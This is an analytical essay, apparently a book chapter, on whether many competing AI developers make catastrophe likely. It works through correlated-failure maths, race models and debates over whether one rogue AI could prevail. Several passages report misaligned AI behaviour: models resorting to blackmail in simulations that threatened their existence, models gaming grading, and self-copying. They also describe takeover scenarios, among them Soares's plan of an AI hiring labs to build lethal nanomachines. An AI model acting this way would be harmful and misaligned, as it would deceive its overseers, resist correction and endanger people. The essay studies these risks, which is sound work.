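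Human cloning is the most encouraging case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Many countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and no international body enforces a ban. So restraint can last for decades even when many groups have the relevant skills.

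However, cloning a child offers little money and no military advantage, and most people find the idea repugnant. AI developers have much stronger commercial reasons to proceed, and governments have military ones. Even in embryo editing, a neighbouring field with similar taboos, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had genetically edited. Most scientists in the field thought this was premature, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

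Nuclear weapons offer a military advantage, yet they have spread more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Alliances, inspections, a treaty and the difficulty of producing enriched uranium or plutonium all helped slow the spread. When one country holds back, another that wants a bomb cannot simply build one instead. Krueger's proposal to restrict AI chips and the energy they use would rely on a similar bottleneck.

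Controls on nuclear weapons limited how many more countries acquired them, but five countries had already tested them by the time the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. If one misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, controls on AI would have to work before the first reckless developer finished building one.

A government can quickly stop a leading developer from offering a model, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026),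 an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then compelled the withdrawal. That month it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

This is evidence that leading companies can be controlled, but we can't infer much from it about a lasting stop. The order covered access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. It did not apply to developers in other countries. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove describes the result as a return to the status quo.

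The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. By October the administration still had not published its framework for dealing with new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, regards the framework as effectively a licensing system.

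### The limits on offer in late 2026

Many people inside the companies now say they would slow down if others did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

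*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The same day, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the call to slow down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

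Amodei's November essay also outlines US legislation that would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. These are still proposals, and they fall well short of a ban. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He can point to steps by the United States and China towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but not to any shared limit on development.

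Lifland thinks domestic rules can't reduce the risk enough. He believes that the world needs many years of slower progress to learn how to align superintelligence, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The US would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

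Both men accept that one country's restraint can last only for a limited time. They disagree about how much time the world needs, and so about whether a US slowdown could last long enough. Someone who expects alignment to take another year or two can hope that a handful of American companies will reach a secured state in time, but someone who expects it to take ten years has to count on China to hold back too, and probably also on countries and companies not yet close to the frontier.

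### Does the belief make itself true?

The claim that someone will build it anyway could be true partly because enough developers believe it and so keep building. Musk gave it as a reason for entering the race. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but reasons that OpenAI would continue if they quit, and that Google would continue if OpenAI stopped.

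Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone who makes this argument believes it. They point out that people at OpenAI did not talk about beating China when the company began, and that anyone who expected a race to be horrible for both countries would at least suggest discussing a treaty.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the reasoning behind the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither side's choice affects the other's, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

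They reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much this can matter. If the rival has a 90% chance of racing when you race and a 10% chance when you don't, racing is worth 2.2 on average (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2) and holding back is worth 2.7 (0.9 × 3). A developer that assumes the race will happen anyway ignores this effect.

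The forecast can still be right even if belief in it helps make it true. If enough customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, the bank may fail as a result, and anyone who predicted the failure will have been right. Likewise, someone estimating the risk from AI should count developers' belief that someone will build it anyway as a reason to expect a reckless deployment. They should not lower the estimate just because the race is unnecessary.

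The charge is a reason not to treat the forecast as certain. A bank run can end when a government guarantees deposits, because customers no longer have a reason to withdraw before everyone else. Limits on AI that developers could verify might likewise stop those who race mainly out of fear of their rivals, though they wouldn't persuade a developer who simply wants to win or doubts there is any danger. An estimate therefore has to allow for the chance that such limits arrive in time. A developer deciding what to do also has to consider its own influence on the others, which an outside forecaster can take as given.

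The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision like this in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium might set off an enormous explosion. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, on this account, started the British bomb project. The side that built the bomb was the one that had feared Germany would build it first, and Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

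## How much risk does each extra developer add?

In the earlier table, a single developer makes a bad deployment 16% of the time, and a group of twenty makes at least one 97% of the time. That jump depends on the developers' errors being independent. Real developers train their systems in similar ways and face the same unsolved problem, so they may largely succeed or fail together. If they do, the other nineteen developers add much less risk than in the table.

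In this section, a developer "fails" if it deploys a dangerous misaligned system by a fixed date, such as 2070. A failure need not lead to a catastrophe, but the critics expect at least one developer to fail.

### Independent failures

Give each developer a 5% chance of failing, whatever happens to the others. As in the earlier table, we multiply together each developer's chance of avoiding failure and subtract the result from 1. For n developers with any failure rate p:

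P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 40% with ten developers and over 99% with a hundred. Adding the ten 5% chances would give 50%, which is too high because it double-counts cases where two developers fail. Each extra developer therefore adds less risk than the one before. The second adds 4.75 percentage points, the tenth about 3 and the fiftieth 0.4.

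*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how a developer could show that its AI is safe to deploy, applies the same formula to subsystems inside one company, such as an AI agent together with the software that monitors it. The report calls the formula a "naive model", partly because people react to failed attempts. A company that catches an AI system attempting something catastrophic will probably watch similar systems more closely or withdraw them, which lowers the chance that later attempts succeed. The same could happen between companies if one developer's near miss frightens the rest.

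They also give a rule for two events that holds whether or not the events are independent:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Let A and B be the failures of two developers. The rule uses the probability of A given that B does not happen. If the second developer's success is a sign that alignment is manageable, that probability is below 5%, and adding a second developer raises the risk by less than the formula for independent failures implies.

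### A common cause

The most obvious common cause is the difficulty of alignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a hard world, where each developer has a 41% chance of failing, and a 90% chance that we live in an easy world, where each has a 1% chance. Each developer's average chance of failing is still 5%, because 0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.05.

If developers fail independently within each world, we can apply the formula to each world separately and then average the results, weighting each world by its probability:

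P(at least one failure) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.59^n) + 0.90 × (1 − 0.99^n)

For ten developers, the hard world contributes 9.9 percentage points and the easy world 8.6, for a total of about 19%. The same method works for any number of worlds. In every column of the table below, a single developer has a 5% chance of failing.

| Developers | Independent | Hard world 41%, easy world 1% | Hard world 50%, easy world 0% | All fail or none do |
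|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 10% | 5% |

With ten developers, the common cause cuts the total risk in this example from 40% to 19%, about the same as the risk from four independent developers. Combining the risk from each company as if they were all independent will therefore greatly overstate the total.

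With a hundred developers, though, the total is back up to 67%, and 57 of those 67 points come from the easy world, where each developer is 99% likely to be fine. The fourth column leaves out that 1% risk, and its total never rises above 10%, however many developers there are. So correlation can remove most of the effect of adding developers, but if each one has even a small chance of being reckless, the effect returns as their number grows.

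Carlsmith's premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, so a reader who accepts it and goes on to premise 4 is already assuming something like the hard world. In the example's hard world, the chance that at least one of ten developers fails is over 99%. This supports the critics who think premise 4 should be close to certain, although that premise also requires a trillion dollars of damage.

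Carlsmith's premises don't cover failures in the easy world, because premise 3 is false there. These failures make up a little under half of the total risk with ten developers and most of it with a hundred. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for all catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. That adjustment is easier to defend if ten developers can build these systems than if a hundred can.

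### Copied systems and copied methods

Even completely isolated developers would face the same alignment problem. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that copying would link their outcomes much more closely. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. A government that doesn't want to depend on a rival's AI may still train its own, but it will probably repeat a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use each generation of systems to help build the next, so alignment or misalignment is likely to carry over.

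Hubinger called this a homogeneous takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from its first advanced forms to far more capable ones. He expected nearly all the systems in it to be about equally aligned, so whether the first was aligned would largely determine whether the rest were.

Hubinger also thought reckless latecomers would arrive as the technology became cheaper, but that the best systems would be well ahead by then, so a latecomer's system would probably be too weak by comparison to threaten everyone. Yudkowsky expects nearly the opposite, that weaker and weaker developers will become able to destroy the world. Hubinger's argument depends on a wide gap between leaders and followers, and Amodei puts Chinese models only 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Still, a few months could mean a large difference in ability if AI is improving very fast.

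One early objection to Hubinger was that similar algorithms don't guarantee similar alignment. Developers fine-tune their systems (train them further on narrower data), and different fine-tuning might leave them with different aims. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly just directs it toward a task. Later evidence counts against that reply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes other researchers' experiments in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. If such narrow training can misalign a system, one careless developer could make a safe model unsafe.

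His prediction about shared methods has held up better. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI models' legal judgements, lists what current language models have in common: overlapping web text, similar architectures, the same basic training task of predicting the next piece of text, and overlapping fine-tuning and alignment procedures.

Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are all cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. All three could fail if AI abilities grew too far or too suddenly, if systems learned to deceive early in training, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it, and they share two other weaknesses.

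The techniques with the fewest of these weaknesses are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that leading companies will pay for them while afraid of falling behind. Competition therefore pushes developers towards the same few safety methods. Dung and Mai's analysis, which they stress is exploratory, rests on argument rather than on tests of the techniques.

### Measured correlations

Several groups have measured how similar AI models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. Coming from the same company raised the figure by only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models' errors matched more often,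 even when different companies had built the models.

That is evidence against the hope that rival companies will make unrelated mistakes. But some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to anybody, and the 60% describes only cases where both AI models have already failed. To use the common-cause model, we need to know how often they fail together.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something closer to this. They had 15 models judge the same claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If both models have the same error rate p, their formula becomes:

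P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example with the hard and easy worlds, ρ is about 0.30, so the chance that two given developers both fail is 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% it would be if their failures were independent.

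So the example's correlation is plausible for AI models. The match shows little more than that, because wrongly accepting a false statement is very different from seeking power.

Even a perfect measurement of ρ would not determine the total risk. Suppose the chance of a hard world is about 15%, each developer there has a 34% chance of failing, and no developer fails in the easy world. The average failure rate is again 5% and ρ is again 0.30, but a hundred developers now produce at least one failure only 15% of the time, instead of 67%. We learn very little from comparing models in pairs about the rare, individual failures that matter most when there are many developers.

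Similar wording is even weaker evidence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that different models give strikingly uniform answers to creative prompts. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the original test for uniformity even though they expressed different ideas. Much of the apparent uniformity came from answering the same question.

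Tests of misbehaviour are more relevant. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had put 16 leading models from several companies into simulations that threatened their goals or continued existence. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others often resorted to blackmail. This shared behaviour suggests a common cause in how the companies train their models, though Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options.

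By 2026 the companies' results had diverged. In similar simulations with 22 models from nine developers, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved at most 1% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved 100% of the time in a scenario involving murder. The low scores may be partly due to models having learned to behave well in this kind of test. That summer, Anthropic (2026) still reported harmful behaviour in simulations with frontier models from six developers. But a problem that initially affects every developer's models can later affect only some of them, because some developers work harder than others to fix it.

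### Racing

Competition can also lower everyone's caution at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

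Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and a win is worth s to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when s/µ = 1/n, so each team settles on:

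s = µ/n, or complete safety if µ/n is above 1

If µ is 2 and only two teams compete, both take every precaution. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 40%, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With ten teams, it is 80%. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by skipping precautions.

Only one AI is ever built in this model, so the danger comes entirely from the teams' weaker precautions, not from more chances for something to go wrong. In the formula for the chance of at least one failure, this means p rises with n. If competition raised each of ten independent developers' failure rates from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 40% to 57%.

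Extra teams can reduce the danger. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and minds losing only half as much. If µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The danger falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

A follow-up, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Teams may cut corners to win if they discover they are close together, but they compete less if they discover they are far apart.

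A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up more than 300 people for a simple race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, with a higher chance of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move just after their rival had, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

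The researchers found these patterns only after their planned predictions, about the size of the risk and players' attitudes to it, had failed. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a misaligned AI could harm everyone. The result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that one developer's recklessness makes others more reckless.

### Differences in caution, law and competence

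Developers facing the same pressure can still respond very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. It also describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoning their earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Companies can evidently move in the same direction on one issue and remain far apart on safety as a whole.

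Developers in the same country are subject to the same laws, so a strict rule might make every American company more careful while leaving a Chinese company unaffected. But rules alone don't determine how careful a company is, since Mistral came last in the index even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI.

The risk each extra developer adds also depends on their competence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different AI models often share an underlying fault even when they fail different tests. But of 254 programs that ran too slowly because of one such fault, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models avoided it. Similarly, human developers may all face the hard problems of alignment, while only the weaker ones make the simple mistakes.

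These differences can cancel the reduction in risk that a common cause seemed to offer. Suppose the same two failure rates apply to developers instead of worlds, so that nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of failing and one reckless developer has a 41% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^9 × 0.59, or about 46%. That is much higher than the 19% in the example with two worlds, and a little higher than the 40% for ten identical, independent developers.

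We therefore can't learn much from an average failure rate without knowing what the uncertainty is about. If we are unsure whether alignment is hard, we should expect developers to fail or succeed together, but if we are confident that most developers are careful and a few are not, we should expect one of the careless developers to fail.

A larger field is also more likely to include a careless developer. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, makes this point about developers that always choose the unsafe option. It adds that such a developer would win, because skipping precautions makes it faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

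Seventy-two is too high for n, though, because most of those projects had no realistic prospect of building a dangerous system soon. The right n is the number of developers who build one before the world reaches a secured state, and it could be nearer to ten than a hundred.

### When many developers fail at once

A common cause makes it less likely that at least one developer fails but more likely that many fail together. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that three or more fail is about 1.2%. In the example with the hard and easy worlds, it is about 8.5%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail.

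So the common cause that lowered the risk in the earlier table would raise it if a catastrophe required three failures, as it might in Carlsmith's scenarios with many misaligned systems.

The same applies to backups. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, any one of which would be enough to keep a system safe. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

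Other developers' AI systems could be a backup of this kind, as Amodei hopes. That is plausible if alignment is easy and one reckless developer fails at it. If alignment is hard, the systems people turned to for help might well be misaligned too.

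## Is one reckless developer enough?

If somebody deploys a powerful misaligned system, whether it leads to catastrophe depends on correction, which means noticing the system and stopping it before it gains lasting power. Carlsmith gives an easy case, in which a laboratory sees its AI try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. He also gives a hard case, in which a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world and could be very hard to eradicate.

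In their third step, that one failure is enough, the critics assume the system will be so capable that people have no real chance to correct it, which is worse than the hard case.

### A system that beats everyone

Soares bases this argument on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he contrasts an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market with one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon.

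Soares thinks such a system would mainly need intelligence. He argues that with only an internet connection, it could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA in a laboratory. If it understood proteins well enough, it could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then killed everyone at once. He also expects this kind of ability to arrive abruptly. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

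If he is right, safety lasts only if a careful developer builds an aligned system first and uses it to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. He calls this a "pivotal action", his term for Yudkowsky's pivotal act. A company that built an aligned system and only sold access to it would leave the next developer free to build a misaligned one. The careful developer also has the harder job, because its system has to stop everyone else without doing terrible harm, while a misaligned system without that constraint can choose from many cruder plans.

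Soares later published a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. A critic who writes as titotal complained that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI will inevitably defeat us, which Soares seemed to treat as almost certain.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied with his reasons for believing it. He argued that evolution did not select human brains for science, so we should expect deliberate engineering to do much better. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, let alone in a second. A mind that could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in view at once might easily find whole fields of science that we have missed. Bensinger also guessed that the world already had enough computing power to run such a mind.

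His main example was the board game Go. Only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional player and the last time a professional beat the best program. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed what humans had learned about the game over 2,500 years after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself.

Bensinger called this a strong hint about science, not a proof. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of practice games in those three days, whereas much of science needs laboratories and slow experiments. Even very strong Go programs had a weakness. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the best in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another program had discovered.

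Bensinger's reasons all compare AI with people who have no AI help. They make it plausible that a superhuman system would beat us in that situation, but they don't cover the case where we have AI systems nearly as capable as the rogue one.

### What the system would be up against

Carlsmith argues that the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the ability of the system. A system skilled at hacking, for example, would have to get past the security of its time, which AI may have greatly improved. Defenders could use specialised programs and any advanced systems that people had kept well behaved.

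He adds that a system can outperform the best human at a job without outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. The system might also need a great many chips to improve itself, and factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that takeover stories get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Persuasion or ordinary economic success would probably not be enough for one system to defeat everyone quickly. He also points out that new technologies usually start crude. The first powered planes flew only a few hundred feet, and many years passed before one could cross the Atlantic. Soares answers that crude nanotechnology might do many impressive things but would not let anyone "90%-save the world".

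Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, objected to Yudkowsky on similar grounds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that we would have very little chance of keeping control if someone were running incredibly powerful misaligned systems on a server farm. But he thinks such systems are very unlikely to appear suddenly in a world otherwise like ours. He expects slightly weaker systems to come first, and thinks that by the time the stronger ones arrive, the weaker ones will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research.

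Christiano also doubts that safety needs a pivotal act. Aligned systems could reduce the danger bit by bit, by helping with alignment research, showing people convincingly that the risk is real, and taking the opportunities that a misaligned system would need to grow very fast. He adds that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would see that as a threat to their existence and respond strongly.

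This is a good reason for a company not to plan a pivotal act, but it doesn't prove that one is unnecessary, since the only plan that would work might also be terrible. Christiano's stronger argument is his prediction that many capable systems will arrive before any overwhelming one.

Despite that prediction, Christiano thinks AI systems could take power in an abrupt "coup". In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Systems from many developers could share that fault. So someone can expect a catastrophe soon without believing that one reckless developer could cause it alone.

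Carlsmith similarly thinks people will be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable systems seek power and also drive most scientific and economic growth, even if no single system dominates.

### Weakest link or best shot?

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "weakest-link" public goods, where everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, from "best-shot" public goods, where everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

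Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to the reliability of computer systems, using the defence of a city as an illustration. If the city has a single wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point, whereas if it has several walls, one inside another, its safety depends on the highest wall. He adds a third case, "total effort", in which safety depends on the sum of the builders' work.

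The critics treat AI safety as a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. If it were a best-shot good, one careful developer could protect everybody, and a reckless developer would matter much less.

Putting numbers into Varian's model shows how much this changes. Suppose that each developer values a working system at 1 and bears a cost of c per unit of safety effort, x. Let the chance that the system works be 1 − e^(−x), so that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. If one developer's effort alone determined the outcome, that developer would add effort until the benefit per extra unit, e^(−x), fell to c. The system would then work with probability 1 − c.

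In the best-shot case, the developer with the lowest cost does all the work, so the probability is 1 minus the lowest cost. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing developer, so the probability is at most 1 minus the highest cost. If the developers' costs are spread at random between 0 and 1, these are the average results:

| Developers | Best shot | Weakest link |
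|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% |

The percentages depend on the formula and the range of costs, both of which we chose for convenience. But the two columns would move in opposite directions under many other choices. Having more developers makes the world safer if the best one can protect everybody, but more dangerous if the worst one can ruin everything. We therefore need to know which case we are in before we can infer anything about the risk from the number of developers.

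Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether it helps to treat AI safety as a public good. In global health, some public goods depend on every country, while others can come from a single source. The world eradicates a disease only when the last country eliminates it, but a vaccine from one laboratory can protect people everywhere.

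AI safety is probably mixed too. A cheap alignment method that works for everyone would be a best-shot good, because only one team has to discover it. Security looks more like a weakest-link good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that strong security at one company gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that criminals or hostile states can exploit.

### Attack and defence

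The balance between attack and defence does most to determine which kind of good AI safety is. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, discusses this as part of the "deployment problem", the question of when a developer should release a powerful system if it is unsure how safe the system is and how close its rivals are. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

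Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will together be strong enough to contain the less careful ones. Their systems could find and repair security holes before a rogue system used them, watch for signs of rogue activity, and compete with rogue systems for money and allies. None of this requires one developer to take control of the world. This approach is closer to Varian's total-effort case, where the careful side wins if it has enough resources.

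However, Karnofsky accepts that attack might be easier than defence, in which case dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. For example, an attacker has to release an engineered virus only once, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. If attack does have this advantage, the world would have to stop almost every dangerous deployment, and he thinks governments might need to threaten cyberattacks or even military force to do so.

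Christiano has defended a more hopeful idea, the "strategy-stealing assumption". If we can align AI, our systems can copy whatever strategy the rogue systems use, and the result depends mainly on which side has more resources. But we would not want to copy some strategies. A system that doesn't care whether people survive can poison the air, while ours would have to keep everyone alive as they fought it. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, Christiano's answer for the worst case is to store people's minds on a computer until the conflict is over, an idea the post calls "dodgy".

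Varian also has a simple model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, in which the outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking.

Humanity has everything to lose, which should make it willing to spend a great deal on defence. But companies and governments each decide separately how much to spend. A company that pays for better defences gets only a small part of the benefit, so it may spend far too little, and a government may do the same if other countries share the protection.

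### The leader's margin and the cost of safety

Even where defence is possible, someone must have capable, safe systems ready in time. Suppose a careful developer is nine months ahead of a reckless one and needs four months to make its system safe. It then has a safe system five months before its rival has an equally capable dangerous one. If safety takes twelve months instead, the dangerous system arrives three months before the safe one.

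If Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers are right, six months of safety work could erase a careful company's whole lead over another American company and much or all of its lead over a Chinese one.

Making an AI system safer can also make it less capable. Dung and Mai call this a "safety tax" and give an extreme example. AI systems like those of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, so we would be safe if everyone agreed to build nothing better. But more capable systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway. A safety method that sacrifices this much capability protects us only if every developer adopts it, which makes it a weakest-link good.

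Carlsmith explains that if safe systems are slower or less capable, this could also put people who use them to stop a misaligned system at a disadvantage. Karnofsky remains nervous even about a world where safety takes only 10% more effort, because so many developers might not bother. But the defenders in that world would have given up very little, and a careless latecomer would have to beat all of them. Of the cases in which alignment is feasible, this is the one where a single reckless developer is least likely to be enough.

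How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. When progress is slow, a system three months ahead may be only slightly better than its rivals, but the same lead could be a huge advantage if AI research becomes largely automated and progress speeds up. That advantage would help a careful leader contain others, but would also make a failure by the leader much harder to correct.

### Are reckless developers less capable?

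A reckless developer would be less of a threat if it were usually well behind more careful developers. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say we can't count on this, because cutting corners often helps a company compete.

They give two examples from other industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in a flight control system before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. In AI, Yudkowsky and Soares point to xAI, which won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 while the latest version of its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

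The examples show that a company can be both reckless and successful, but they are weaker evidence that recklessness causes success, because Volkswagen and Boeing were already very large before these scandals. Regulators also had time to respond in both cases. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not allow this kind of correction.

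Among AI developers, the situation in 2026 is a little more encouraging. The Future of Life Institute failed three developers on safety (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), and none of them was making the strongest public models at the end of the year. But they were not hopelessly behind, and better grades don't prove that the leaders are careful enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that every leading company is reckless, it doesn't help that the most reckless ones have weaker models.

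A reckless group may not have to build its own system. Hackers who steal a model's weights get its abilities without training it, and the theft would erase a nine-month lead in a day. Soares imagined a state that already had a copy of a leading company's code. Karnofsky therefore wants a careful developer to focus mainly on alignment but also to make security a priority.

### Learning from a failure

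If people stop one misaligned system, they still have to prevent the next one. A failure they survive might help by frightening them into acting.

Soares has little hope of this. In the same comments, he calls COVID-19 a "10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics" and predicts that it won't even end gain-of-function research, which has few supporters and doubtful benefits. AI, by contrast, has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing, but pointed to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less damage than the pandemic and still provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power.

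Carlsmith then imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by turning off the entire internet. He would expect research bans afterwards, and perhaps threats to bomb any country that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, though he thought it very unlikely that an AI could kill 50 million people but not everybody.

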